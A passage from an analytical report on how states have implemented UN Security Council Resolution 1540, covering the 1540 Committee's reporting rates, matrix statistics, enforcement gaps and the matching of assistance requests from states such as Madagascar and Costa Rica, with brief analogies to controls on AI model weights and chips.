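Three of the eight states that have never reported are probably Somalia, The Gambia and Guinea, the subject of *Somalia, The Gambia and Guinea encouraged to comply with reporting requirements*, an undated notice from Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. The other five can only be narrowed down to states that were on the Committee's 2006 list of non-reporting states or that joined the UN afterwards, which only Montenegro and South Sudan have done. Most of the 62 states on that list have since reported, including Liberia and Mozambique. North Korea was also on the list, and if it still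 has not reported, a shortage of staff is probably not the reason.

### What the early reports contained

Under the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, each state decides the format and contents of its first report. Yemen's five lines and the 61 pages from the United States each count as one report.

Olberg, then a research associate at the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, a disarmament group, checked 48 reports for what governments had done since the resolution passed. The 1540 Committee had received these reports by June 2005, 47 from states and one from the European Union. They listed 27 new measures and 50 more being planned. Seven of the 48 reporters had adopted something new under OP2, the duty to pass criminal laws, and two had done so under OP3(a), the duty to account for and secure sensitive materials. Eighteen mentioned no new measure.

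The permanent members had drafted the resolution but set a weak example in their own reports. Russia commented on every provision, more fully than any other state in Olberg's sample, but like China it named no step taken after the resolution was adopted in April 2004. The United States listed projects dating back to 1954, and its only new item was an assistance project in Asia. France had tightened an order on dangerous biological agents, and the United Kingdom had adopted rules against disclosing uranium enrichment technology. Olberg reasonably notes that large countries already had much of the necessary law, but he thought they might have made more effort to show they were acting.

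Two countries linked to the Khan network submitted different kinds of reports. Pakistan was among the first to report and described a new export-control act that also applied to Pakistanis working abroad. Malaysia, where one of the network's main businesses had operated, left out the paragraphs on accounting for materials and on borders.

Olberg did not treat the thin results as non-compliance. Six months was too short for most parliaments to draft and pass a law, and a member of the Committee's staff told him that many states did not understand what the resolution required of them. His sample probably makes the average state look better than it was, because it includes most of the larger and richer countries but only Nigeria and South Africa from sub-Saharan Africa and only the Marshall Islands among small island states.

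The first reports mostly listed laws that already existed. Olberg considered this a partial success because some states had finally begun to carry out a chemical weapons treaty they had ratified about a decade earlier. Governments required to report on model weights and advanced chips would have far fewer existing laws to list.

### Who wrote again

Olberg expected the second round to be the real test, because by then the 1540 Committee would have sent each state a matrix showing which duties its report had not addressed, and states could no longer claim to be confused about what was required. By April 2006, 79 of the 129 states that had reported had replied, and the Committee estimated that their answers added about 67 per cent more relevant information. Replies varied widely by region. Of the twelve sub-Saharan African states that had reported by then, only South Africa sent anything further.

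To keep the information current, the Committee then recommended that states treat reporting as a continuing process, partly to reduce repeated requests, and the Council agreed. In Resolution 1673 the Council "calls upon" states to send a first report but only "encourages" them to add to it, and it set no date for the next one.

The Committee's 2022 comprehensive review showed that, of the 185 states that had reported, 61 had done so once, 28 twice and 96 more often. Only 75 states, or 39 per cent of UN members, had provided any new information since 2016. By August 2025 states had submitted 539 documents in total, and the Committee had received additional information from just two states in its latest reporting period. If the split among reporting states has barely changed since 2022, the 96 that had reported more than twice account for about 420 of the 539 documents.

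Some national reports are more than a decade old. Liberia last reported in 2013, and at a workshop in Monrovia in April 2026 its officials considered updating that report to reflect current laws and institutions.

### Acceptance or formality

Near-universal reporting shows that governments accept the Council's right to ask for reports. India, Pakistan, Cuba, Iran, Egypt and Indonesia had all questioned in 2004 whether the Council could make law for other states. By April 2006 all six had reported and answered the Committee's follow-up request. Iran repeated in its report that it saw the resolution as a short-term step, but it still covered every paragraph. Olberg thought the early response was high by the standards of other UN bodies. Some outsiders came to treat the request as an order. Crail (2008) wrote in *UN Report Urges Progress on WMD Controls* that the Council had "required" reports,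 and PGA calls them mandatory.

Submitting a report did not mean that a state had done what OP2 and OP3 demand. Crail noted that in 2008 most reporting states had adopted very few of the 313 measures on the Committee's list. A report was also the easiest way for a government to look cooperative, and 69 of the UN's 193 members have written to the Committee once or never. For that third or so, reporting seems to have been a one-time formality at most. Some one-time reporters may have had nothing new to say, since a small country's laws on nuclear material can go decades without changing. But that explanation is less convincing for 2016 to 2022, when the Council was asking for updates and about six states in ten sent none.

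The favourable reading fits perhaps half of the membership, the 96 states that have written to the Committee three times or more. Even among these states, interest appears to have faded. The Committee received answers from 103 states over about eight months in 2007 and 2008, but new information from 75 between 2016 and 2022.

The Committee is now repeating the exercise of 2007. To prepare for the comprehensive review due by December 2027, it has begun updating every state's matrix and asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. UNODA's newsletter, which covers events up to 29 June, does not include a count of the replies. The British expert on the Committee told it that the United Kingdom would use the review to fully update its own matrix, but the country has reported diligently since 2004. More will depend on replies from the 61 states that had written to the Committee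 only once.

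## Which laws states have passed, and whether they are enforced

Governments report to the 1540 Committee in whatever form they like, so their reports are hard to compare. The Group of Experts therefore records what it learns about each country in a separate matrix, with the same fields for every state. The first version, from 2005, had 382 fields, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012). Most evidence of how far states have carried out OP2 and OP3 comes from counting the fields that the experts have filled.

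### How the experts fill in a matrix

Each row of a matrix covers an act or control that the resolution names. Under OP2, for example, one row covers possessing a weapon. An expert looks for a national law that forbids private persons to possess nuclear weapons and a penalty for breaking it, then does the same for chemical and biological weapons, so the row has six fields.

The experts compile each state's matrix mainly from its own reports and add other official information, including what governments have told other international organisations, according to the 1540 Committee's web page *1540 Matrices*. The other sources matter more as the reports age. When the experts revised the matrices in 2014 and 2015, they had to rely increasingly on published government material, according to the Committee's 2016 comprehensive review, *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant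 to resolution 1540 (2004)*. A working group of the Committee then considered the drafts, each government could comment on its own draft, and the Committee approved the final versions. The Committee publishes a matrix only if the state agrees.

Experts can mark a field with an X, a question mark or "NA" (not applicable), or leave it blank. An X means either that the Committee considers the state to have taken a relevant step or that the state has cited a legal basis for one. A question mark means that the law cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. "NA" is for states that have declared in a binding instrument that they hold no such materials or facilities. A blank means that the experts had too little information.

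The 1540 Committee warns that an X in a state's matrix does not show that the state has fully met the obligation, and it does not show whether anyone applies the law either. A blank is also ambiguous, because a country may have an adequate law that no expert has found. The Committee describes the matrices as "not a tool for measuring compliance", which probably also makes it easier for governments to agree to publication. It nevertheless used them to measure progress in its 2016 review, since it had little other evidence.

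These counts from the 2016 matrices give an idea of the range:

| Field | States with a law | States with an enforcement measure |
|---|---|---|
| Use of chemical weapons | 175 | 159 |
| Manufacture of nuclear weapons | 146 | 117 |
| Possession of biological weapons | 116 | 103 |
| Means of delivery for nuclear weapons | 41 | 37 |
| Accounting for nuclear materials in use | 179 | 108 |
| Physical protection of chemical materials | 55 | 52 |
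| Physical protection of biological materials | 50 | 44 |

Most of the 179 states with an X for nuclear accounting received it because they have a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which they declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Only 108 had domestic measures to enforce the accounting.

Governments built their export controls around goods that cross borders, but an engineer can email a design or teach someone how to use it without anything passing through customs. Lawyers call this an intangible transfer. The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) counted 73 states that included technologies as well as goods in their control lists, up from 62 in 2008. It counted 66 states with controls on intangible transfers, up from 46, and 47 that controlled what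 foreign nationals could learn inside the country, up from 18. A stolen file of model weights would most likely leave by intangible transfer, and about two-thirds of UN members had no recorded rule for it.

By 2016 progress on technology had almost stopped. The Committee counted 73 states with nuclear technologies in their export controls, against 69 in 2011 on its revised figures. (The revised 2011 figure is lower than the one published at the time, which is fairly typical of this data.)

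### The results for 2020, and how far they can be compared

The most recent full results date from 2020 and appear in the Committee's 2022 comprehensive review. The experts had recorded 79 per cent of possible measures for OP1, 77 per cent for OP2, 51 per cent for the border and export controls in OP3(c) and (d), and 40 per cent for accounting, securing and physical protection under OP3(a) and (b). By weapon type, the rate was 61 per cent for nuclear, 58 per cent for chemical and 50 per cent for biological.

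OP1 scores highest partly because it is the easiest to satisfy. In 2016 the Committee credited 139 states under this paragraph for explicitly committing to give no support to non-state actors, which a state can do in one sentence of a letter.

| Duty | Fields per state, 2016 | 2011 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP1: no support | not in the total | 67% | 72% | 79% |
| OP2: prohibitions | 78 | 51% | 66% | 77% |
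| OP3(a)–(b): accounting, securing, protection | 98 | 37% | 42% | 40% |
| OP3(c)–(d): border and export controls | 156 | 38% | 43% | 51% |
| OP2 and OP3 together | 332 | 41% | 48% | about 54% |

Some of these percentages are calculated from the Committee's numbers. The 2011 rates for OP2 and OP3 are the 2016 rates minus the increases the Committee reported that year, and the 54 per cent is an average that gives each paragraph the weight it had in 2016.

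The average state had 134 of 330 possible measures in 2011, or 41 per cent, and 159 of 332 in 2016, or 48 per cent. The 1540 Committee described this as an "absolute" increase of about 7 per cent, by which it meant percentage points. The number of measures grew by about 19 per cent. The Committee's review uses both kinds of percentage, since elsewhere it calls a rise from 115 states to 152 a 32 per cent increase.

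The increase of about 6 per cent from 2016 to 2020 also seems to be in percentage points. The weighted average of 54 per cent is six points above 48, whereas a 6 per cent rise would have brought the rate only to 51. The rates by weapon rose more, from 51 to 61 per cent for nuclear, from 50 to 58 for chemical and from 42 to 50 for biological. If every field still counted as it did in 2016, both ways of dividing up the matrices would give about the same total, but the totals differ slightly.

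The likely reason is that the Committee changed the template in 2017. An earlier revision in 2013 mostly simplified the layout and added recent treaties, and left the number of counted fields almost the same. The 2017 revision was meant to reduce the number of fields and take account of how much a state can make and export. The 1540 Committee (2018) planned to convert all existing matrices to the new format during 2018.

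In 2016 the Committee counted all 193 states against all 332 fields, which gave 64,076 possible measures. A country with no nuclear material was counted as lacking rules on how to store it. If the new template dropped fields like that, the percentages would rise even if no state passed a law. But the rate for OP3(a) and (b) fell, and nobody has suggested that governments repealed their security rules. The comparison between 2011 and 2016 is sounder. The one between 2016 and 2020 shows that prohibitions and trade controls kept growing, but not by how much. The 2027 review may have the same problem, since the experts briefed the Committee on the template in November 2025 as part of the preparations.

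Earlier trends are even harder to interpret. The 1540 Committee reported in 2011 that at least 140 states had laws to prohibit the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, up from 65 in 2006. But only 115 states prohibited non-state actors from manufacturing nuclear weapons, and only 112 prohibited them from manufacturing biological weapons, so many of those laws must have had gaps. The 2006 figure is also doubtful, because many states had not yet reported and the experts had much less information about them. Some of the growth since then reflects laws the experts found later.

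The same 2011 report states that 63 countries had at least one measure to penalise non-state actors in 2008. It also states that 96 countries had at least one enforcement measure for chemical weapons alone that year. The two figures cannot both be right under one definition, so the increase from 63 to 166 states that the Committee reported in 2011 is much too large.

The average state's share of the possible measures rose from about 30 per cent in 2008 to 41 per cent in 2011, and the number of states with 30 measures or fewer fell from 63 to 21. But regions differed widely. In 2016 the overall share of measures in place was 85 per cent for Western European and other states, 80 for Eastern Europe, 41 for Asia-Pacific, 39 for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 28 for Africa. The gap was widest in border and export controls, where Africa had 18 per cent and the Western group 90.

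### Why prohibitions came quickly and security slowly

A government can fill in much of the OP2 section of its matrix with one vote in parliament, and sometimes without one. In some countries the constitution turns a treaty into domestic law once the state joins it. Others already had a penal code or an anti-terrorism law that covered part of OP2. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to ban most of the acts in OP2, and in 2016 chemical weapons had the highest rate of recorded prohibitions, at 74 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for biological weapons and 61 per cent for nuclear weapons.

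The gaps in the OP2 section tend to be in areas that no treaty covers. The 1540 Committee attributed the very low number for nuclear means of delivery, 41 states, to their absence from both the nuclear treaties and the terrorism conventions. The terrorism conventions leave another gap, because laws based on them generally require proof of terrorist intent. Such a law might not apply to a smuggler who sells a nerve agent for profit, though OP2 does. The Committee found that even states that had written all the relevant conventions into national law often had not covered everything in OP2.

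Physical security takes much more than passing a law. Officials have to find out which laboratories, factories and hospitals hold dangerous materials, license them, set standards for locks and guards, send inspectors, and pay for all of this every year. Legislators can copy a prohibition from a model law, but each state has to compile its own inventory of dangerous materials.

Many governments also have little nuclear material to secure. The Committee noted that one of the UN's regional groups had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four, and that regions that used less nuclear energy had lower rates for securing nuclear materials. It would be unreasonable to fault an island state with no reactor for a low score. The 2016 matrices did not account for this, and the Committee suggested in its review that doing so might be useful.

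This excuse is weaker for chemicals and pathogens because, as South Africa's ambassador pointed out in 2004, usable materials turn up in places like hospitals, which practically every country has. Yet the rate for biological materials under OP3(a) and (b) was 27 per cent in 2016, the lowest of the three. The 1540 Committee's *2016 Comprehensive Review* (2016), a background paper for the consultations that June, noted that global treaties impose relatively few binding rules on biological security. States therefore had few separate obligations to act, and in most countries no regulator was already doing the work.

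The number of states with chemical security laws barely changed between 2011 and 2016. States with laws on the physical protection of chemicals rose from 53 to 55, while those with laws on securing chemical production fell from 74 to 69. Numbers for biological materials also fell. The experts recorded 62 states with laws on accounting for the production of these materials in 2011 and 52 in 2016. The number fell because they read the same laws more strictly the second time and found that some applied more narrowly than they had thought, so the lower figure is probably more accurate. When the Council endorsed the review in December 2016, UN Press (2016) listed the lack of progress on security among its findings.

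### Whether the resolution caused the laws

The rising numbers do not show that Resolution 1540 caused the increase, because states had other reasons to pass most of these laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention required many of the prohibitions, and safeguards agreements required nuclear accounting. A country that ratified the conventions on terrorist bombings or terrorist financing had to change its criminal law anyway, and could then cite the new law to the Committee.

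The number of states with a law against financing prohibited nuclear activities rose from 66 in 2008 to 125 in 2011 and 158 in 2016, among the fastest increases in the 1540 Committee's matrix. But most of these were laws against terrorist financing and money laundering. Many governments were trying to meet the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly names countries with weak controls, which can make it harder for their banks to do business abroad. The 1540 Committee has no comparable power. The Committee found that few states had separate legislation on financing proliferation, and some governments told it they didn't know how to put such controls into practice.

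One way to look for an effect of the resolution itself is to check whether states carried out duties that no treaty imposed. The evidence is mixed. No treaty required laws on nuclear means of delivery, and the number of states with one rose only from 30 in 2008 to 41 in 2016. The chemical treaty does not require states to prohibit transporting a chemical weapon, but the number that do rose from 31 in 2008 to 50 in 2011 and 106 in 2016, which would be good evidence that the resolution had made a difference.

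The data on transport look unreliable. In 2011 the experts recorded 76 states with enforcement measures against transporting chemical weapons but only 50 with a law against it, and a state can hardly punish something it has not forbidden. In 2016 both numbers were 106. Part of the increase probably came from correcting the records. But the corrections would have to be extensive to explain the whole rise from 31 to 106, and it is reasonable to think that some governments added the word "transport" to their laws because OP2 contains it.

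A law can be a response to Resolution 1540 only if the state passed it after April 2004. Few of the early reporters that Olberg checked had adopted anything new under OP2 by the middle of 2005, but they had had little more than a year to do so. Later matrices are less useful for identifying responses to the resolution because they mix new laws with old ones. The 1540 Committee admitted in 2016 that some of its newly recorded measures came from laws that states had adopted before 2010.

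Statistical studies face a more basic obstacle: the resolution bound every UN member on the same day, so there are no unbound states to compare with the rest. States did differ in how much attention they got from the Committee. The Committee noted that Africa's rate rose by ten points from 2011 to 2016, and that this corresponded with closer work with African governments and with the African Union's decision in January 2013 to promote the resolution. But states that started with low rates gained about twelve points on average, compared with about four for states that started high. Africa started lowest, so its ten-point gain is roughly what one would expect without any special attention. African states also make up much of the low-starting group, so this comparison can't rule out that the Committee's work helped.

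Eastern Europe is a better case for the favourable reading, since it gained ten points from a much higher starting rate. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had a mandate from its members to help them carry out the resolution, and more than half of the national action plans the Committee had received came from its region. Several countries there were also adopting European Union law, including export controls on sensitive goods, because they hoped to join. The OSCE's help and the adoption of EU law probably both contributed to the gain.

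The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, has ranked countries' trade controls independently of the Committee since 2017. Its Peddling Peril Index gives credit for enforcement as well as legislation, which makes it a useful check on the matrices, but it has no baseline from before the resolution passed in 2004. In 2018, Salisbury, Stewart and Viski edited a book on how to measure the resolution's success, which was still an unsettled question.

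Resolution 1540 probably had its largest effect by helping states finish laws they were already working on. A justice ministry that was drafting a chemical weapons law could take from the resolution a list of further acts to include, and officials who wanted an export-control law could tell their parliament that the Security Council required one. The resolution alone does not seem to have produced much in countries that had no treaty duty, no outside pressure and no industry that needed controls.

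### Penalties, prosecutions and the Islamic State

OP2 requires states to enforce their laws as well as adopt them. The matrices have enforcement fields, but these mostly record whether the law provides for penalties. A state can have an X in one of these fields without ever having opened a case.

An X for border controls can be weak evidence of what happens in practice. In 2016 nearly every state had a relevant legal framework, 178 of them for nuclear materials, which is unsurprising because nearly every state has a customs law. Fewer gave their border officers technical support, with 99 doing so for nuclear materials and 79 for chemical ones. Much of this support was radiation scanners, which cannot detect a nerve agent, and a general-purpose customs computer system. Export licensing had a similar weakness. Checking who will actually use the goods is the best defence against the front companies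 that worried South Africa's ambassador in 2004, but only 77 states had taken steps to do so, compared with 114 that licensed nuclear-related exports.

Prosecutions would be more direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret. A country that has never prosecuted anyone may have no smugglers, or its police may not know what to look for. The best-known cases are weak evidence of the resolution's effect. Courts in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland convicted members of A. Q. Khan's network in the years after 2004, but largely for earlier deals and under laws that these countries already had. Other countries, such as Malaysia, lacked adequate export controls when the network was operating there. A fair test would be whether a state that wrote its first such law because of the resolution has since used it against someone, but the matrices have no field for that.

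The most serious known failure came in Syria and Iraq, where the Islamic State had chemical weapons. The Council had set out in 2004 to keep such weapons from terrorist organisations. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded in August 2016 that the group had used sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, in the Syrian town of Marea a year earlier. In 2017 they found it responsible for another mustard attack, at Umm Hawsh, also in Syria, in September 2016.

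Resolution 1540 depends on governments that control their own territory, so its failure where they lack that control does not show that it failed everywhere. Syrian and Iraqi police could not enforce their countries' penal codes in the large areas held by the Islamic State. The 1540 Committee noted in June 2016 that the group also earned large sums from illicit trade and recruited people whose skills might serve a weapons programme. It cited improvised chemical weapons in the Middle East as proof that such attacks were "not a theoretical prospect", but did not discuss which controls had failed. That December the UN Security Council (2016) recalled that states must inform it immediately of any violation of Resolution 1540, and that it had invited the investigators to brief the Committee.

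Most of the controls that could have made a difference were in OP3. Neighbouring states could have watched for purchases of equipment and ingredients, many of which have ordinary industrial uses, and Syria and Iraq could have secured their chemical stocks before they lost control of the storage sites. By the 2016 review, 138 of the UN's 193 members still had no recorded law on the physical protection of such chemicals.

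## Smaller states and the matching of requests with offers of help

Many of the states without such a law are poor, small or both. OP7 invites other governments to help them. The 1540 Committee collects the requests and offers of help and tries to match them, a process it calls matchmaking. In most years it has received only a handful of requests, and it has often failed to find anyone to meet them.

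### Why small states fall behind

Resolution 1540 makes much the same demands of a small government as of a large one. Officials have to review the criminal code, find out which laboratories hold dangerous materials, and train customs officers. In its 2024 request for help, Madagascar named six ministries that would take part: defence, foreign affairs, finance, public security, health and higher education.

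The officials who bring such ministries together often have other jobs. The request from the Permanent Mission of Madagascar to the United Nations (2024) lists the country's contact for the resolution as a general who also directed a military plant. According to UNODA, Haiti's contact is a first secretary at its New York mission who also covers the Security Council and one of the General Assembly's main committees. In a small ministry, the same few people may also prepare the yearly declarations under the chemical and biological weapons treaties and the reports to the Council's other committees.

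A government with no reactor and no chemical industry has little reason to put carrying out Resolution 1540 first. The 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* acknowledges that many states want help with things they consider more important, such as development. It suggests building the resolution's requirements into projects they already want, since better customs posts and safer transport serve both purposes. This is sensible advice, but it makes meeting the requirements depend on whoever runs the development projects. Madagascar also asked the Committee to help explain non-proliferation to its own senior politicians, so its officials had presumably struggled to interest them.

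Some governments doubt that the duty concerns them, and Council members have shown some sympathy. During the 2016 review, a few worried about placing an undue burden on "small, no-risk countries", according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)*. Their worry is fair for physical protection.

The argument is much less convincing for trade. The 1540 Committee replies that traffickers work across borders and can use any state's territory for transit or trans-shipment (moving cargo from one ship or aircraft to another on the way). The Khan network sent centrifuge parts made in Malaysia to Libya through Dubai, though neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates was trying to build a bomb. Free zones suit this kind of trade because traders can store and repack goods there with fewer customs formalities. Shipping registers also matter because, on the high seas, normally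 only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. Two of the world's largest registers belong to Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

The same reasoning would apply to small trading hubs that handle advanced chips, but it does not make every small state important. The states that have made an effort are not always the ones with busy ports. Lesotho is landlocked inside South Africa, but by 2016 it had hosted a visit from the Committee and written a national action plan, according to *AU to keep building on progress to curb WMD*, an article from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation.

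### Where the gaps are

African states had the lowest rate in the 2016 matrices, 28 per cent, and Latin America and the Caribbean and Asia-Pacific were also far behind Europe. The Institute for Security Studies reported that the number of measures in Africa had risen by almost 61 per cent between 2010 and 2015. This is compatible with the ten-percentage-point gain in the Committee's review, because Africa started from only about 18 per cent. Thirteen of the 17 states that had not yet sent a first report were African.

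Regional averages hide large differences. The UN's Asia-Pacific group includes both Japan, where officials from 29 countries attended the 32nd Asian Export Control Seminar in February 2026, and Nauru, an island with about 12,000 people. Even in Southeast Asia, which trades heavily, only six of ASEAN's eleven members had export-control laws by March 2026, according to UNODA.

Requests for help come from three regions. A chart by UNICRI (2024), the UN's research institute on crime and justice, appears to show 14 requests from Africa, eight from Asia-Pacific and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean as of June 2024. Asia-Pacific has about as many UN members as Africa, so its governments seem to ask less often.

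### From the template to a provider

A government first has to decide what kind of help it wants. The Committee and its experts can help it draft a national report, an action plan or a request for assistance, and can support a national event. For anything larger, such as detection equipment, licensing software, a review of its laws or training for border officers, it needs help from another state or an organisation.

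The government then downloads a template from the Committee's website. The template has ten boxes for marking which parts of the resolution the request concerns, and spaces for the aim, the details and any earlier help on the same subject. Madagascar ticked eight boxes when it asked for a review of its laws. Officials who need help filling in the template can email the Group of Experts.

The state's New York mission then usually sends a diplomatic note to the chair of the Committee, though UNICRI explains that a state can also put the request in a national report or an action plan. The Committee posts requests on its website and sends them to the states and organisations that have offered help. An interested provider replies, and the two sides then have to agree on content, dates and money. Meanwhile, the experts report to the Committee on each request's progress. Their own proposals pass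 only if no Committee member objects, according to Security Council Report (2026).

UN News' *Three dozen UN Member States offer to help others prevent weapons proliferation* described the first 36 offers, which were often terse. Many of those governments wanted specific requests and limited their help to their own region. A poor state may not know enough about its own gaps to write a specific request, and it may not have a neighbour that offers help. By late 2025 the list had grown to 46 states and 20 organisations, only ten more states in about two decades.

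Some of the offers are good. *Legislative assistance to implement UN Security Council 1540* describes one from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. Its lawyers will help a government draft the necessary legislation for free, either remotely or in its capital. Equipment and staff cost more than legal help.

### How many requests came in, and how many were met

| Period | Requests | What is known of the outcome |
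|---|---|---|
| From the first comprehensive review to 2016 | 14 | 45 offers, very few of which led to help |
| 2016 to 2022 | 38, from 35 states | 20 still listed as open in 2022 |
| 2020 | 6 | no figure |
| 2021 | 4 | no figure |
| 2022 | none for matching; 2 for national events | Madagascar held its workshop with support |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 5 | no figure |

The rows for 2020 to 2022 overlap with the one above them.

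Between the first comprehensive review and late 2016, the Committee had about three offers of help for every request, but Security Council Report found very few cases in which a reply directly addressed the request and help followed. For example, a provider with a ready-made course on border security may offer it to a government that wanted something else. The review called matchmaking one of the Committee's most challenging functions. The Institute for Security Studies reported that the outgoing chair, Román Oyarzun Marchesi of Spain, regretted the failure to improve it during his tenure.

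The number of requests then rose to 38 between 2016 and 2022. Only ten of these came in 2020 and 2021, so most must have arrived before the pandemic. Since 20 requests were still open in 2022, the Committee had closed no more than 18, or a little under half. The share it met is probably lower, because a government can also withdraw a request or find help elsewhere. In its briefings to the Council, the Committee reports how many requests and providers there are, but not how many requests led to help.

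The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2022) lists the four states that asked for help in 2021: Botswana, Sierra Leone, Tajikistan, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2023) reports that no request in 2022 needed matching. Madagascar and Sierra Leone had asked only for technical and financial support for national events. The pandemic probably reduced demand, since the Committee also held no regional training for contact officials in 2021 or 2022, but in-person meetings had resumed by then.

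The figures for October 2024 to October 2025 are little better. The 1540 Committee (2025) reports five requests for help in that period, while 66 states and organisations were offering it. The regional rates from the matrices suggest that small states still lack what they need, despite the small number of requests. Filling in the form well takes some of the expertise that a state is asking for, and a government that has heard of others waiting for years may see little point in applying.

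The low numbers of matched requests understate how much help reaches small states, because much of it never passes through the Committee. Nobody seems to have counted this other help. Many states draw on programmes of the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that are older than the resolution. In February 2026 India and UNODA trained more than 20 officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Mauritius, Namibia and Tanzania, in trade controls. Botswana and South Africa held a joint exercise on export and border controls in November 2025.

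### Madagascar's unanswered request

Madagascar had engaged with the resolution more than most poor states. It had hosted a visit from the Committee by 2016, and it received technical and financial support for workshops in June 2019 and November 2022. Officials drew up an action plan at each workshop, the first for 2019 to 2022 and the second for 2023 to 2026.

On 28 March 2023 Madagascar's New York mission asked for help in carrying out the second plan. Nearly a year later, replying to a letter from the Committee's chair, the minister of the armed forces wrote that Madagascar had "not received any specific response". He asked the chair to relaunch the request and attached three forms, asking for money to hire experts who would check the country's laws against the resolution, similar support to draw up a national control list, and training for officials along with visits to see how other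 countries run their controls.

In a note of 5 December 2024, Madagascar's Permanent Mission to the United Nations repeated its request for help and also asked for special equipment for customs posts. By then, almost halfway through its four-year action plan, the government had reviewed the plan and found that some activities were behind schedule and that it had too few technical staff and too little equipment.

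The Committee was not solely to blame. Madagascar reported that it had contacted international experts in 2023 and begun negotiations, so somebody had shown interest. Its requests were also broad, and it wanted money to recruit experts, whereas some providers, such as VERTIC, supply the expertise themselves. A good broker might have noticed how close the request was to what these providers offer and proposed an adjustment. But Madagascar had done nearly everything the Committee recommends, and for more than a year and a half the procedure produced no definite answer.

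Benin's request was much simpler. On 15 January 2025 the Permanent Mission of Benin to the United Nations (2025) sent a one-page letter asking for support with a workshop to prepare an action plan. Benin hoped to hold the workshop by the end of March. *What's New*, the 1540 Committee's dated list of changes to its website, shows that the Committee published the letter on 16 July. The Committee may have answered Benin privately much earlier, but any provider who relied on the website would have learned of the workshop more than three months after its planned date.

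### The revision of November 2024

The Committee knew that the procedure was slow. It had already revised the procedure in 2010, after the Council urged it to do more on assistance, according to the International Peace Institute. The second revision took more than three years. The experts presented a paper on the mechanism in August 2021, and in November 2022 the Council told the Committee to review how well the mechanism worked. The Committee's meeting summaries mention a draft of new procedures in August 2023 and further talks in October 2023 and in 2024. The Committee approved the update in November 2024.

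The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) gives the purpose of the changes as sharing information about requests, handling replies and delivering help faster. The most visible changes are the Committee's *Voluntary assistance offer template* (2024), for providers, and a new template for requests, which followed in January 2025. Vague replies were the main problem in 2016, and standard forms should make it easier to see which offer fits which request.

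Only about five requests have gone through the new procedure, so it is too early to judge the results. The Committee now probably discusses requests less often, which may work against the procedure, though the work between meetings may matter more. It discussed the status of requests in May, August and December 2024, and in July and October 2025. A British diplomat who works on the Committee told UNODA that from 2026 it discusses the findings of its assistance reports every six months.

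The revision does not change why providers decline requests. They still choose whom to help and pay for it themselves. Under a faster procedure, Madagascar could have learned within weeks that nobody wanted to fund its customs equipment. That would have been an improvement, but Madagascar would still not have had the equipment.

### Costa Rica's action plan

An action plan can make a request easier to meet, because officials have to agree on priorities before they ask. The number of states with a plan rose from 35 in early 2022 to 38 a year later. By November 2025 it had reached 39, an increase of only one state in more than two and a half years. The Committee had received 48 plans in total by then, including nine updates to earlier plans.

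Costa Rica began work on a plan in August 2025, at a workshop led by the Inter-American Committee against Terrorism, a body of the Organization of American States (OAS). A second workshop followed in San José on 29 and 30 April 2026. UNODA organised it with the OAS body and the 1540 Committee, Germany funded it, and the UN's office in the country hosted it. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended, and they began turning the government's priorities into specific measures. DHL explained how it screens shipments and customers.

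Several things helped Costa Rica. The foreign ministry coordinated the work and called it a nationally led process. The OAS already knew the country, and the organisers had found a donor for the second workshop. Costa Rica is also far richer than Madagascar and has more officials to send. UNODA does not mention a request waiting for a match in its account of the process. Together, the OAS, UNODA and Germany seem to have done what the Committee's procedure is supposed to do, and the two workshops were only eight months apart.

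UNODA's description of the process as a model for other states is premature, because Costa Rica had not finished its plan by June 2026. Madagascar also went through workshops with outside support, in 2019 and 2022, and its difficulties began when it asked for help with the measures in its plan. A two-day meeting costs a donor little and produces a document, but reviewing laws or equipping ports takes years, and Costa Rica does not yet know whether anyone will support that work.

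### Regional coordinators

A regional coordinator is an official who follows the resolution across many countries, speaks at their workshops, and puts governments in touch with people who can help. UNODA has one for Africa and one for Asia and the Pacific. The OAS has its own coordinator in the Caribbean, as in Latin America, and the OSCE has one for its members. They all met for the first time on 21 May 2026.

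Working through regions gained support after April 2016, when the African Union brought together states that had asked for help and potential providers. In its review that year, the 1540 Committee called this the first such meeting and a genuine platform for matchmaking. At a meeting like this, a provider can ask what a vague request means and the government can revise it on the spot. The OAS took a similar approach at a meeting in Washington in February 2026, where organisations working on the resolution in Latin America and the Caribbean went through the region's gaps and pending requests to see which they could cover.

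Coordinators can also spare small ministries some work. The coordinator for Africa used the April 2026 workshop in Monrovia on the Biological Weapons Convention to raise Liberia's outdated report and its contact officials, so Liberia did not have to organise a separate meeting or find different people to attend. He left templates and guidance, and UNODA expected to follow up with technical support. UNODA also planned a workshop for July 2026 in The Gambia, which is probably one of the eight states that have never reported.

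Before regional coordinators took on much of this work, small states depended more on visits by the Committee. The 1540 Committee (2013) reported that its members and experts went to Grenada and to Trinidad and Tobago in 2013 to identify gaps and needs. Mozambique invited them the same year but did not send its first report until 2021 or early 2022. It has since become one of the more active African states and in November 2024 co-hosted a training course in Addis Ababa for the region's contact officials. Its record suggests that personal contact can work, but very slowly.

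According to Security Council Report, the experts' analysis for the 2016 review also found that states which took part in more events on the resolution had implemented more of it. This is weak evidence that the events led states to pass laws, since governments that already care about non-proliferation are more likely to attend. The coordinators also have very heavy workloads, with the one for Africa covering 54 countries.

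### Less money for the work

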